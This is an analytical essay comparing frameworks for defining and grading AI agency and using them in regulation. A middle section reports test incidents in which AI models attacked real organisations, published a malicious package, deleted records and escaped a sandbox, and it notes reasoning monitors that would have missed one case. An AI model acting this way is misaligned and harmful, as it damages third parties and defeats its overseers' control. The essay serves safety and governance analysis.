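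It seems simpler to accept that agenticness, on this definition, includes some generality than to separate what a model knows from what it can get done. A narrow system then loses points for being narrow, however independently it works within its field. The separation would treat generality as knowledge and measure goal complexity by the tasks completed, which fits the white paper's description of GPT-4 as surprisingly knowledgeable but able to complete only a limited range of real-world tasks. But it is hard to apply, because answering questions about programming and law looks like a display of knowledge.

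### Six lists side by side

Later writers borrow from both lists. Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, takes efficacy and planning from Chan and colleagues and combines them with goal-directedness, autonomy and intentionality, which here means acting for reasons. Bent builds on OpenAI's components and adds temporal coherence, a system's ability to operate consistently over time by keeping track of its state and its past. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, compare seven definitions from computer science and settle on autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality.

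In the table, "part of" means that the item also covers other things, and a dash means that the list has no clear counterpart.

| What the item concerns | Ngo | Chan and colleagues | Shavit and colleagues | Dung | Bent | Kasirzadeh and Gabriel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pursuing an objective | consequentialism | goal-directedness | assumed | goal-directedness | goal-directed behaviour | part of goal complexity |
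| Long or difficult plans | planning; scale | long-term planning | goal complexity | planning | goal-directed behaviour | goal complexity |
| Working without detailed instructions | – | underspecification | – | – | – | part of autonomy |
| Working without supervision | – | part of directness of impact | independent execution | part of efficacy | autonomy | autonomy |
| Dealing with the environment | – | directness of impact | environmental complexity | efficacy | environmental interaction | efficacy |
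| Coping with change | flexibility | – | adaptability | part of autonomy | learning and adaptation; part of autonomy | part of goal complexity |
| Range of tasks | – | – | part of goal complexity | – | – | generality |
| Unity or continuity | coherence | – | – | – | temporal coherence | – |
| Self-understanding | self-awareness | – | – | part of intentionality | – | – |

The lists agree most on plans and the difficulty of goals, which all six include in some form, but they measure different things. Ngo asks how wide a range of plans a system considers, Chan and colleagues ask whether its decisions depend on one another, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also count trade-offs among aims and constraints on how to achieve them.

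Bent matches OpenAI's goal complexity with Chan and colleagues' long-term planning, which is reasonable. Her match between independent execution and directness of impact works less well. Suppose a program analyses financial markets all week without supervision but can only recommend trades. It ranks high on independent execution but low on directness of impact, because a person still decides whether to trade.

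Autonomy causes the most confusion because three lists include it and each defines it somewhat differently. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel define it as the capacity to act without external direction or control. Bent's definition is similar but emphasises recovering from errors and handling surprises. Dung counts a system as minimally autonomous if it can start acting by itself, and as highly autonomous if it also relies more on learning than on built-in knowledge. Dung says that ChatGPT lacks even minimal autonomy, because it starts acting only when someone sends it a prompt. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, however, credit an early version of ChatGPT with partial autonomy, because it composes its answers unaided.

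Kasirzadeh and Gabriel count human supervision under autonomy, while Dung counts it under efficacy. Dung reserves high efficacy for systems that act on the physical world without human assistance or monitoring. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel use "efficacy" for how much a system can change its environment and how much that environment matters to people. A closely supervised robot at a power station could therefore have high efficacy on their account and low efficacy on Dung's.

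"Coherence" has the same problem on a smaller scale. Ngo uses it to mean that a system is unified behind one plan, while Bent uses it mainly to refer to memory and state tracking. A system with an excellent memory could still pursue conflicting aims. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) later describes temporal coherence as logical consistency across memory, context and intent, which is closer to Ngo's meaning because it includes intent.

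Only Chan and colleagues give underspecification its own heading, but the idea is more common than the table suggests. Lassiter and Bent quote Anthropic's current definition of agents, which requires language models to direct their own processes and keep control over how they accomplish tasks. OpenAI's current definition requires only that systems independently accomplish tasks on a user's behalf. A system could meet OpenAI's definition by running a fixed script without help.

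### Abilities and arrangements

Ngo's column is empty in the rows on instructions, supervision and the environment because he describes how a system thinks. The other lists also describe how people have set the system up and how closely they watch it. A company might take a language model that drafts emails for approval, remove the approval step and connect it to a payment system. The network would stay the same, as presumably would its planning and self-awareness, but the system's directness of impact and efficacy would rise sharply. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel say that the profile of one underlying model may vary hugely with its environment and tools.

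The purpose of each list explains most of this. Ngo was asking which systems would seek power, and we can learn little from an approval step about what a system would do without one. People who govern AI products have to decide whether to require that step. Nobody yet knows how to require that a model have less self-awareness, but regulators can restrict a system's tools or insist that someone be able to interrupt it, and Shavit and colleagues recommend practices of both kinds.

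Mixing abilities with arrangements makes a low score ambiguous. A system may show little independent execution because it fails without help, or because its owner insists on checking everything. In the second case, the system could quickly become much more agentic if the owner stopped checking. Shavit and colleagues describe independent execution as an ability, but in practice the evidence often concerns what a product's settings allow.

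Bent mentions a proposal by the policy writer Richard Whitt that would help here by separating what a system can do from what someone has permitted it to do. Whitt borrows OpenAI's measure, which he calls "agenticity", and adds "agentiality", the degree to which a system is actually authorised to represent its user.

### A longer combined list

In their July 2026 review, *Towards Agentic AI Governance*, Raji and Bashir narrowed more than 3,000 search results to 21 peer-reviewed works, from which they compiled eight attributes of agentic AI. They link goal complexity to 16 of the works, autonomy to 15, adaptability and environmental interaction to 14 each, and learning capability to 13. They link workflow optimisation and multi-agent systems to nine each, and temporal coherence to only one, Bent's paper.

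The four attributes with the most support therefore roughly match OpenAI's four components, and of the additions, only learning capability has nearly as much support. But the counts are a rough guide to agreement. Raji and Bashir list Chan and colleagues' 2023 paper only under goal complexity, although directness of impact would fit under environmental interaction at least as well, and they omit underspecification. Their definition of autonomy mentions perceiving, learning and planning, so it overlaps with several of the other attributes. They also say that readers can sometimes infer an attribute from a work as a whole when it isn't named.

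Workflow optimisation and multi-agent systems appear in none of the six lists above, and neither is obviously a matter of agency. Streamlining a company's workflows is one use for an agent. Coordinating with other agents is a useful skill, but a system that works alone may be just as much an agent. The combined list seems to have grown partly by adding features of products on sale in 2025. That may be useful to a buyer, but it makes the list less suitable for judging whether future products are agents.

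Governments also struggle to define agents. In January 2026, Singapore released a governance framework for agentic AI, which Raji and Bashir believe was the first of its kind. The framework acknowledges that there is no consensus definition of an agent and instead relies on common features, such as planning and acting with some independence over several steps towards a goal the user defines.

### Choosing systems for the AI Agent Index

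Researchers have used the lists directly to decide which products to examine. In *The AI Agent Index*, Casper, Bailey and colleagues (2025) built a public database of 67 agentic systems available by the end of 2024. They declined to define "agent" and instead looked for systems that showed a combination of Chan and colleagues' four characteristics to a significant degree. They excluded systems that were not meaningfully more agentic than ChatGPT-4o, a chatbot that could hold open-ended conversations and search the web. They also required generality, which is not among the four characteristics, by excluding systems that could not accomplish a diverse range of tasks, such as tools that only propose fixes to code.

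A benchmark product is easy to understand, but it leaves a lot to judgement, since Casper and colleagues set no threshold for any one characteristic. The next edition is much stricter. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, began with 95 candidates and kept 30. A system had to meet all four of these agency criteria:

- autonomy: it can do most tasks independently, though it may need a person's input for critical decisions;
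- goal complexity: it can pursue a high-level goal without step-by-step instructions and can reliably make at least three tool calls by itself;
- environmental interaction: it can choose its own tools and has write access to a computer, so it does more than talk to its user;
- generality: it can handle underspecified instructions and adapt to new tasks.

Staufer and colleagues took these criteria mainly from Chan and colleagues and from Kasirzadeh and Gabriel. Underspecification has moved again and is now part of generality. The criteria are at least easy to check, because anyone can find out whether a product has write access. But three tool calls is a very modest test for a goal such as "make money", which Staufer and colleagues give as an example of a high-level objective.

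Systems also had to be publicly available and general-purpose, and to pass at least one test of impact, such as having a developer worth a billion dollars or more. The index therefore lists important agents rather than every system that qualifies as an agent. Inclusion also depends on how systems are assessed. Casper and colleagues left out IBM's watsonx because it was no more agentic than ChatGPT-4o, but the later edition includes it. The product may have improved in the meantime, but Staufer and colleagues also assessed the most capable agents that customers could readily build on such platforms, which would raise a platform's score even if the product had not changed.

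Staufer and colleagues found that one product could have very different degrees of autonomy. A single autonomy score for ChatGPT would hide most of this variation. A chat application might answer a single question under its user's direction, then carry out a long research task while the user watches. On business platforms, people are often closely involved in designing an agent, which then responds to incoming emails with nobody involved.

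The index also shows why such scores could be useful for oversight. Perplexity's Comet, an AI web browser, was among the most autonomous systems in the index, and users had little chance to step in once it had started. Staufer and colleagues found no safety evaluation of it as an agent. Across all 30 systems, they found no public information for 135 of the 240 entries on safety, evaluation and social impact.

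### The objection that agency is relational

All of these projects assume that agency, or agenticness, belongs to a system. Timaite and Castelle's *Agents without Agency* calls this a mistake and criticises Chan and colleagues, Shavit and colleagues, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel by name. Timaite and Castelle draw on sociology and linguistic anthropology to argue that people attribute agency to one another in particular social situations. They quote the anthropologist Laura Ahearn, who held that agency is not a measurable quantity, so it is not useful to speak of having more or less of it. On this view, researchers should ask when people start to treat an AI system as an agent. In one study they cite, some people who talked with a chatbot saw it as an agent and others did not.

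Their own account has two parts. Flexibility covers controlling one's behaviour, designing it to accomplish something and anticipating how others will react. Accountability covers being open to praise or blame, having a right to act and having a duty to act. They compared six definitions of agents from the 1990s and found that all included control and design, but only one, by Cristiano Castelfranchi, included any form of accountability. They think this gap is convenient for AI companies, which could blame opaque "agents" for their own failures.

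A defender of the lists can partly agree, since whether a system works without supervision does depend on its relations with people. Several lists already score this, and Bent adopts a definition of autonomy as relational and graded. But a property can depend on a relation without depending on what anyone thinks. If an AI system buys a plane ticket without asking, it has done so whether or not the user regards it as an agent. Dung similarly holds that goals consist in objective patterns of behaviour and do not exist only relative to an interpreter.

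The defender can also point out that flexibility is itself a short list of capacities. Timaite and Castelle allow these capacities to be spread over several people and machines, and they mark them as present or absent instead of grading them. Still, someone has to find out whether a system, alone or with its user, can anticipate how others will react. Measuring that looks much like what the other lists are meant to do.

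The objection is stronger on accountability, because no score for planning or efficacy determines who should answer for a harm. Chan and colleagues would agree, since they separate agency from responsibility, but Timaite and Castelle also predict what companies will do and what the public will believe. The evidence they cite doesn't clearly support the pessimistic version of that prediction. They mention research suggesting that when a robot causes harm, people are more likely to look for another human to hold accountable. That is reassuring about ordinary people's instincts, but it is little evidence of what a company's lawyers will argue.

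Timaite and Castelle propose that regulators license AI agents, so that the law defines what each may do and who is responsible for it. They cite California, which has both granted and revoked permission for driverless cars to operate. Losing a permit presumably doesn't change how well a car drives, so its ability score should stay the same, while a measure of authorisation such as Whitt's would fall to zero.

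## Grading each dimension and drawing an agentic profile

A list of dimensions doesn't help a regulator much until someone decides what counts as a little or a lot of each. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel grade each of their four dimensions on a six-level scale from 0 to 5. They published these scales in April 2025 and a paper on agentic profiles in *Nature* in 2026.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel arrived at the dimensions by comparing seven definitions that computer scientists wrote between 1995 and 2024. In the earliest, by Russell and Norvig, an agent perceives its environment and acts on it. Franklin and Graesser added in 1997 that an autonomous agent acts over time "in pursuit of its own agenda". Wooldridge's 1999 definition refers to the objectives a system was designed to meet. The four recent ones include OpenAI's and a description of simulated characters who cook breakfast and go to work. Kasirzadeh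 and Gabriel find autonomy, efficacy and goals in all seven. They concede that generality is not explicit in every one, but include it because it matters so much to debates about AGI.

This reading of the definitions is generous. Russell and Norvig's definition doesn't mention independence or goals, and the only words Kasirzadeh and Gabriel can cite from it as evidence of goals are those about acting on the environment. The comparison shows that the four dimensions are familiar in computer science, but not that computer scientists agree on them.

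### The four scales

Three of the scales are simple lists of levels. The principal, as in principal-agent theory, is whoever directs the system.

| Level | Autonomy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | acts only as the principal dictates | no goal | no task in any domain |
| 1 | does one automated task; the principal directly oversees the rest | one goal, pursued fairly directly | one task, such as a single game |
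| 2 | does a range of tasks; the principal stays engaged, ready to take over | one goal that takes a more complex sequence of actions | closely related tasks, such as board games |
| 3 | does most tasks; the principal gives input on critical decisions | a complex goal split into subgoals, each pursued fairly directly | domains that need different cognitive abilities |
| 4 | does all tasks in certain circumstances; the principal oversees the others | many subgoals to balance and sequence, some hard in themselves | most domains of human cognitive work |
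| 5 | does all tasks without oversight | creates its own goals without limit and interprets underspecified ones | all human cognitive tasks |

The autonomy scale is adapted from the Society of Automotive Engineers' scale for self-driving cars. A level 2 car combines several automated functions while the driver stays engaged. A level 3 car drives itself in suitable conditions, but a person has to be able to take over. A level 4 car needs no driver in those conditions, and a level 5 car never needs one.

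The scale is less precise for agents in general than for cars. Driving is one job with fairly fixed parts, such as steering and braking, so it is clear what doing all of it means, but nobody has a list of all the tasks of a general assistant. Suppose an agent arranges a holiday in twenty steps and asks for approval only before paying. If each step counts as a task, the agent is at level 3, because it does most tasks alone and asks about a critical one, but if the whole holiday counts as a single task, it hasn't completed any task by itself.

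Kasirzadeh and Gabriel don't regard level 5 as a goal, because the principal would lose control. They would accept it only for a system with robust alignment, limited capabilities and fully contained effects.

Efficacy is more complicated because it combines two ratings. One is causal impact, which runs from mere observation to near-total control of the environment. In between are constrained impact, which is local and temporary, and intermediate impact, which is substantial and lasting. The other rating is the type of environment. A simulated environment has controlled boundaries, and someone can often reset it. In a mediated environment, the system affects the outside world only through people who interpret its outputs or act on them. In a physical environment, it handles tangible objects with no human in between, and the results may be irreversible. A matrix turns the two ratings into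 one level:

| Causal impact | Simulated | Mediated | Physical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observation only | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Constrained | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Intermediate | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Comprehensive | 3 | 4 | 5 |

Below the top row, the matrix follows a simple rule. Number the three remaining levels of impact i = 1, 2, 3 and the three environments e = 1, 2, 3, and efficacy is

E = i + e − 1

One step up in impact therefore counts the same as one step towards the physical world. A system that completely controls a simulation gets the same score as a robot that can barely affect a real room. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give no argument for treating the steps as equal, but they call the values heuristics and say that the weights may need adjusting and that speed, scale and reversibility could be added.

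### Whether the suggested measures fit the scales

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also suggest ways to put numbers on some of these levels, while admitting that choosing and validating the measures is still a significant task. For causal impact they suggest empowerment, the measure that Wilson and colleagues used to sort simulated agents. Formally, it is the capacity of the channel from an agent's actions A to its later sensory inputs S:

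empowerment = max I(A; S)

The mutual information I(A; S) measures how much the later input reveals about which action the agent took, and the maximum is over all the ways the agent could choose its actions. An agent with four buttons has an empowerment of two bits if the buttons produce four distinguishable readings, and zero if they all produce the same reading. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel use a value between 0 and 1, with impact classed as constrained below 0.33, intermediate up to 0.67 and comprehensive above that.

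This works well at the bottom of the scale, because a system that can only observe has zero empowerment. It works less well higher up, because empowerment reflects how many outcomes an agent can bring about and tell apart, regardless of how large or lasting they are. A switch that either floods a valley or leaves it dry provides one bit of empowerment, which is less than four buttons that each turn a lamp a different colour. Effects that the agent never observes don't count, although they may be the ones a regulator cares about most. The division into thirds also looks arbitrary.

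One of several candidate measures of goal complexity is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest description of a goal and the conditions for achieving it. But "cure every cancer" is a very hard goal with a short description, while flicking a light switch in a particular random sequence of ten thousand ons and offs takes a long description but no planning.

Another candidate comes from the theory of computation. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel link level 1 to the class P, which contains problems a computer can solve in time that grows only polynomially with their size. They link levels 3 and 4 to NP, which contains problems whose solutions a computer can check that quickly, and level 5 to problems no algorithm can solve. Their own ratings don't fit this scheme. They put the Go-playing program AlphaGo at level 2, but deciding who can win from a given Go position, on boards of any size, is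 at least as hard as every problem in NP. Their definition of level 5 also includes interpreting underspecified objectives, which an ordinary chatbot does whenever someone types a vague request.

A more practical measure is the length of the longest tasks that a system can complete reliably, based on how long people take to do them. Longer tasks usually involve more subgoals, so task length should roughly follow the scale. There are exceptions in both directions. Typing up a thousand handwritten forms takes a person days but involves almost no planning, while a diplomat may have to balance many aims in a ten-minute call.

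Kasirzadeh and Gabriel start from Morris and colleagues' definition of generality as the range of tasks on which a system reaches a target level of performance. Morris and colleagues rate breadth and performance separately. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's generality scale separates them less strictly, because levels 1 and 2 refer to mastery while level 3 requires only that the system operate successfully in different domains. A mediocre generalist therefore scores higher than an excellent specialist, which is reasonable for a measure of breadth but makes the word "mastery" misleading.

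They name no measure for autonomy. *A Review of Agentic AI in Cybersecurity* mentions a method by Cihon and colleagues, who inspect an agent's code to assess its independence and the oversight it requires. Code can show that an agent has to wait for approval before acting, but presumably not whether the person approving reads the request first.

### Profiles of four systems

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel draw profiles of four systems to show how the scales work:

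| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

AlphaGo chooses its moves alone, but people start and end its games and deal with technical problems. It has a single goal, and its actions affect nothing outside the game. ChatGPT-3.5 can handle many kinds of request, but a person has to begin each exchange and check the answers, and it affects the world only through its readers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet can also control a browser and carry out longer sequences of actions without direct supervision. Waymo's driverless taxi balances safety, speed and comfort on real roads, but it can only drive.

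Some of these ratings could easily have been different. AlphaGo does everything by itself during a game, which sounds like "all tasks in certain circumstances", or level 4. It also has a lot of control over the result, but Kasirzadeh and Gabriel treat its impact as constrained because it can't change the rules. If they had called its impact comprehensive, its efficacy would have been 3, the same as Claude's. ChatGPT-3.5 gets level 3 for goal complexity, which requires splitting a goal into subgoals, although they say it lacked the reasoning to do this for sufficiently complex requests. A difference of one level between two systems therefore doesn't mean much, and any ranking based on these profiles has the same problem.

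All four systems also reflect the time when they were built. Mollick (2026), in *Agency and Agents*, points out that AI used to act only when someone asked it for something in a chat window, which is no longer always true. Osmani (2026), in *Agentic Autonomy Levels*, describes "manager" agents that start work when something triggers them, delegate to helper agents, check the results and come back with only the decisions a human must make.

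An agent of this kind would score higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet on at least one scale. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel did not make these ratings themselves, but their definitions suggest a 4 for autonomy, because the agent can complete whole projects alone in suitable conditions, and a 4 for goal complexity. Generality would be a 3 or 4, depending on whether the underlying model can work in most domains of human thinking. Efficacy is much harder to rate.

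### Software that acts on real computer systems

The matrix has no column for the environment of an agent that deletes a company's customer records. The environment isn't mediated, because the agent deletes the records without going through a person. It isn't physical, because the agent touches no tangible object, and it isn't simulated, because the customers are real.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel introduce efficacy with an example of this sort, contrasting a financial adviser that can only recommend trades with one that executes transactions worth millions. The first belongs in the mediated column, but the second doesn't clearly fit any column. They compromised on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, describing its environment as primarily mediated but noting that it could act more directly by sending instructions to other programs. That was reasonable while most of its work was talking to a user.

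They say environments differ in how long changes last, whether anyone can reverse them and how they affect others. By their own criteria, a bank's live database is more like a road than a conversation. The simplest fix would be to widen the physical column to include any setting where a system's actions take real effect without a human step. The trading agent would then score 3 if its impact was constrained and 4 if it was intermediate.

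A series of failed safety tests shows how much the choice of column matters. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic describes four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during tests of their hacking skills. In each test, which an outside partner had built, the model had to retrieve hidden information from another machine in a fictional scenario. The prompts told the model that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it online. No prompt specified which systems it was allowed to attack. Each run involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work without any human turns.

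In the incident that worried Anthropic most, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the main public repository for Python software. To do this it needed an account, which required an email address, which in turn required a phone number. It tried and failed to get money to pay for a number, and eventually found a free email provider that PyPI hadn't blocked. The package stayed online for about an hour, according to Anthropic's first report on the events, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Fifteen real systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database. In another incident, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as its fictional target, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.

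Nobody had altered the models. A model with intermediate impact would have had an efficacy of 2 in the closed simulation that the testers thought they were running. With the wider physical column, the same model in the same run has an efficacy of 4, while its other three scores can stay the same. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel did not assign these ratings either. Moving from the simulated to the physical column raises efficacy by two levels for any model that can do more than observe.

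A model's profile depends on its setting, and in these cases the testers were wrong about the setting. *Agent-initiated socio-technical reconfiguration* separates what an agent can do from what it is permitted to do, much as Whitt does, and adds a third category for what it actually does. The paper is about agents' power over their own configuration, but the distinction applies more widely. For example, an office employee may have full administrator access and use hardly any of it. For safety, an efficacy rating should reflect everything the agent can actually reach, including any access nobody intended it to have.

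Checking the connections may not be enough to establish this. Anthropic contrasts its cases with one that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026, in which several OpenAI models escaped from an isolated test environment by exploiting a previously unknown software flaw. They then reached the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Those models had in effect raised their own efficacy. A rating that relies on an agent being confined to a simulation is therefore accurate only if the agent can't escape.

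Even a correct profile would have missed much of what went wrong. In July, Anthropic attributed its incidents mainly to operational failures, because the models kept describing their surroundings as simulated. By September it had concluded that the models' reasoning was biased towards believing this and that they had been reckless. When its researchers re-ran Mythos 5 from various points in the transcript with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model's behaviour changed little until the evidence was unambiguous. In a simulated replication, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for two newer models. The four scales don't obviously account for that difference.

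*Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents (2025)* proposes dimensions that come closer: preference rigidity, independent operation and goal persistence. It proposes measuring and controlling them through representation engineering, which means finding and adjusting patterns in a model's internal activity. Goal persistence seems relevant to a model that goes to such lengths for an email address. But measuring a model's internal activity can't replace grading its efficacy, because it doesn't show whether the test machine is connected to the internet.

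### Matching oversight to the profile

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel want regulators to use each dimension for a different decision. Autonomy determines how closely someone should watch an AI system. At level 1, periodic review may be enough, while at level 4 they recommend continuous monitoring and a way to override the system.

Agents with greater efficacy can do more harm, so they should meet stricter safety requirements. Agents in simulated environments may need only basic controls, whereas those that operate vehicles or critical infrastructure need thorough safety measures and impact assessments. After the misconfigured tests, the advice about simulations looks too relaxed for highly capable agents. Anthropic now thinks test environments increasingly need the same security standard as any other system its models run in.

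Goal complexity affects how people can check that a system is doing what they want. They can check a program that summarises documents by comparing its summaries with human-written ones. For a system that makes long plans or trades off several values, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel recommend more elaborate methods, such as examining the model's internal reasoning. Anthropic's experience suggests that this will be difficult. It tested monitors that read a model's written reasoning after the event, and they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led them to treat the events as unreal.

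An agent's generality determines how broadly rules should apply. A specialised agent can cause serious trouble in its own field but probably not across the economy, so rules for that field may be enough. A general agent can spread risks from one sector to another and may replace workers in many of them.

Most existing regulation instead sorts systems into categories, such as the risk tiers in the EU's AI Act. Engin and Hand (2025), in *Toward Adaptive Categories*, argue that fixed categories suited systems with narrow functions but fail when a single model can both summarise articles and support clinical decisions. A system can also change without a new version or purpose. For example, doctors may come to trust an advisory diagnostic tool so much that they rarely overrule it, so that it makes the decisions in practice while still being labelled "advisory".

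Engin and Hand would track three dimensions: who makes the decisions, how far the system operates without human intervention, and how responsibility is distributed. Regulators would then set thresholds on them. One threshold is the point at which people can no longer check every output and have to rely on samples. Another is the point at which a system goes from giving recommendations to exercising authority, a distinction the efficacy matrix has no column for. An algorithm crosses this second threshold if it declines suspicious payments automatically instead of flagging them for a person to review.

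Engin and Hand would keep categories. Doctors define "overweight" and "obese" by thresholds on body mass index, and banks adjust their lending thresholds as the economy changes. Similarly, the AI Act's tiers could set baseline requirements while the dimensions guide oversight within each tier. Engin and Hand warn that companies won't know which rules apply to them if thresholds move too often.

The case against relying on categories alone is convincing, but the analogies make the alternative look easier than it is, because authority is harder to measure than height or weight. Engin and Hand suggest that hospitals detect shifts in authority by recording how often clinicians override a system, but a low rate might mean either that the clinicians have stopped thinking or that the system is usually right. Engin and Hand acknowledge that quantifying a system's position on each dimension remains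 a problem.

### An application to benchmarks

The levels also easily get lost when somebody applies the dimensions. In *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements*, Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026) used Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's four dimensions to define an agent, and had a language model screen more than 1,300 papers for benchmarks that tested agents in this sense. They wanted to know whether a public body could use any of these benchmarks to judge if an agent was suitable for its work. They argued that a good benchmark should test connected steps of a process, use realistic public-sector tasks, and report cost and fairness.

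No benchmark met all these criteria. About 78% of the papers reported neither cost nor fairness, and only one reported both. Rystrøm and colleagues screened papers by whether or not they tested an agent, so they didn't need the scales. Since no benchmark passed, a stricter definition of an agent wouldn't have changed their main result, but a looser one could have by letting in papers they had excluded.

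### Legal, moral and collective agency

In *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems*, Fourie (2026) objects that a profile describes how agentic a system is but not what type of agency it has. Fourie classifies agency as legal or moral, individual or collective, and human or non-human, which gives eight types. Three are conventional, such as the legal agency of a corporation, which is collective and non-human. Three are contested, including the moral agency of nations. The last two, individual non-human agency of a legal or a moral kind, are controversial, and these are the types that would apply to a single AI system.

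Fourie thinks the debate has focused too much on moral agency, which sets a very high threshold because it concerns intentions and inner motives. Legal agency is the ability of a legal person to create, change or end rights and duties by acting. Having rights isn't enough for legal agency, since a child has rights but generally can't make a contract. Fourie suggests considering legal agency for an AI system when nobody can adequately trace its behaviour to a particular human decision. The system's legal agency would supplement the responsibility of developers and owners without replacing it.

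Fourie cites Anthropic's July report, among others, as evidence that such cases are arising, and says that nobody has attributed the models' actions to the company or its developers. The report is a weak example because Anthropic said in it that it was approaching the fixes as if the responsibility were its alone. That falls short of accepting legal liability, but it hardly suggests that no responsible human could be found.

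Still, Fourie is right about what the profiles leave out, and finer scales wouldn't capture it. A small company with no employees can own property and be sued, while a driverless taxi with an autonomy of 4 can do neither. A profile can provide at most some of the evidence, because a system that works unsupervised for long periods is more likely to do things that are hard to trace to anyone's decision.

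An agentic profile also depends on whether it describes an individual agent or a group. Osmani says that a single autonomy level cannot capture work with many agents. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel allow the principal to be another AI system, so a helper that does one narrow task under a manager agent's direct oversight has an autonomy of 1, while the team it belongs to may have an autonomy of 4. Both ratings can be correct, but a regulator who looked only at the helpers would require periodic review of a system that needs continuous monitoring.

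## Minimum conditions for counting as an agent

An agentic profile shows how a system scores on each dimension, but not whether the system is an agent. If a thermostat scores 1 on one scale and 0 on the rest, one reader might call it a very weak agent and another might deny that it is an agent at all. Regulators who write rules for AI agents have to decide what counts as one, because they need to say which products the rules cover. Without a minimum condition, a profile also has the same problem as Russell and Norvig's definition, since it makes a pocket calculator an agent with low scores.

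*When Intelligence Becomes Agency* separates whether a system is an agent from how much agency it has, and describes its minimum as "a floor, not a score". Once a system has at least partial versions of the paper's five elements, more complete versions raise its degree of agency but don't affect whether it is an agent. Someone may authorise a system below the floor to act for them, but the paper calls such a system a "delegated system" rather than a delegated agent.

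A writer can set a minimum for agency by requiring a certain level on each graded scale. Staufer and colleagues did this for the AI Agent Index, which excludes systems that only converse with users. Dung instead makes one dimension a condition for all the others, while Bent states three requirements before grading anything.

### Dung's five dimensions

Dung describes a lower and a higher level for each dimension:

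| Dimension | Minimal level | High level |
|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | seeks or maintains certain states in many situations, despite disturbances | calculates the expected value of actions from what they lead to and how good that would be |
| Autonomy | starts acting by itself | also relies more on learning than on built-in knowledge |
| Efficacy | controls a physical or virtual environment while a human supervises and assists | achieves its goals in the physical world without human help or monitoring |
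| Planning | has learned that some outcomes are worth reaching for what they make possible later | makes coherent plans over long periods |
| Intentionality | has beliefs | can also reflect on its reasons and endorse or revise them |

A system meets the minimal level of goal-directedness if attributing a goal to it helps people predict, understand or control its behaviour, which is Dennett's test. Bacteria qualify because they reliably avoid harmful substances. A table doesn't, and neither does a pocket calculator, because it doesn't keep seeking out or maintaining any particular state.

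The high level requires more than habit. A rat that presses a lever out of habit has learned that pressing tends to bring a reward in this situation. A rat with goal-directed control represents both the food and the fact that the lever delivers it, and combines the two. Psychologists distinguish these cases by making the food unattractive and seeing whether the rat stops pressing. Ngo would call only the goal-directed rat consequentialist, but both rats meet Dung's minimum.

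Dung accepts the uncomfortable result that people with locked-in syndrome, who can communicate only with their eyes, lack efficacy. They are still agents, with high scores on every other dimension, so scoring zero on efficacy doesn't rule out agency.

Planning counts only if it involves learning, so an insect's purely instinctive food storage would not count. The planning of reinforcement learning agents does count, because they learn to pass up an immediate reward for a larger total reward later.

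Intentionality is the most demanding dimension. The philosopher Patrick Butlin argues that some reinforcement learning systems already act for reasons, because they represent facts that count in favour of their actions. Dung replies that this is only goal-directed control, and that acting for reasons requires beliefs, which a system can combine with different goals and adjust to new evidence. The system may also have to recognise its reasons as reasons. Dung draws no sharp line between levels of intentionality, but the highest consists of reflection, so beliefs without reflection presumably belong lower. None of the five dimensions requires consciousness by definition.

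### The randomly moving robot

Dung holds that a system without minimal goal-directedness also scores zero on the other four dimensions, and so is not an agent. This is easy to accept for planning and intentionality, because a system with no goals has nothing to plan for and no goal-related reasons.

Autonomy and efficacy are harder cases. Dung considers a robot that selects its movements entirely at random. Nobody starts or steers it, and it can knock things over without help. Dung concedes that, strictly speaking, it might behave autonomously and efficaciously. But its behaviour would have no systematic purpose, and Dung thinks real independence from outside control arguably requires a system to have its own goals.

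Dung's definition of efficacy already contains the conclusion, because it refers to the effects of a being's goal-directed behaviour. The definition of autonomy requires only that a system set itself in motion, which the robot does. Dung introduces the stricter notion of "real independence" at this point, and a critic could reject it. The step therefore looks more like a stipulation than an argument.

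The stipulation is sensible, though. For people who reject it, Dung also gives a rule under which a system fails to be an agent only if it misses the minimal level on every dimension. The random robot would then be an agent, because it meets the minimum for autonomy. Few people would want to call it one, since it resembles Grace's twitching creature.

But setting all the scores to zero loses information. If the robot is holding a chainsaw, a safety inspector needs to know that the robot starts by itself and can injure bystanders without any human involvement. Dung could keep those scores and require goal-directedness only for being an agent, and the robot would still not count as one.

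Which systems count as agents depends largely on which systems have goals. Dung says that people can best predict a sufficiently complex language model by attributing to it the goal of accurate text prediction. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues instead that a model that has only learned the patterns of human text is not goal-directed, and that developers typically make it so by training it further on instructions and human feedback. The paper's reason is that having a goal means choosing between that goal and its negation, and a system needs some persistent state to keep track of the choice.

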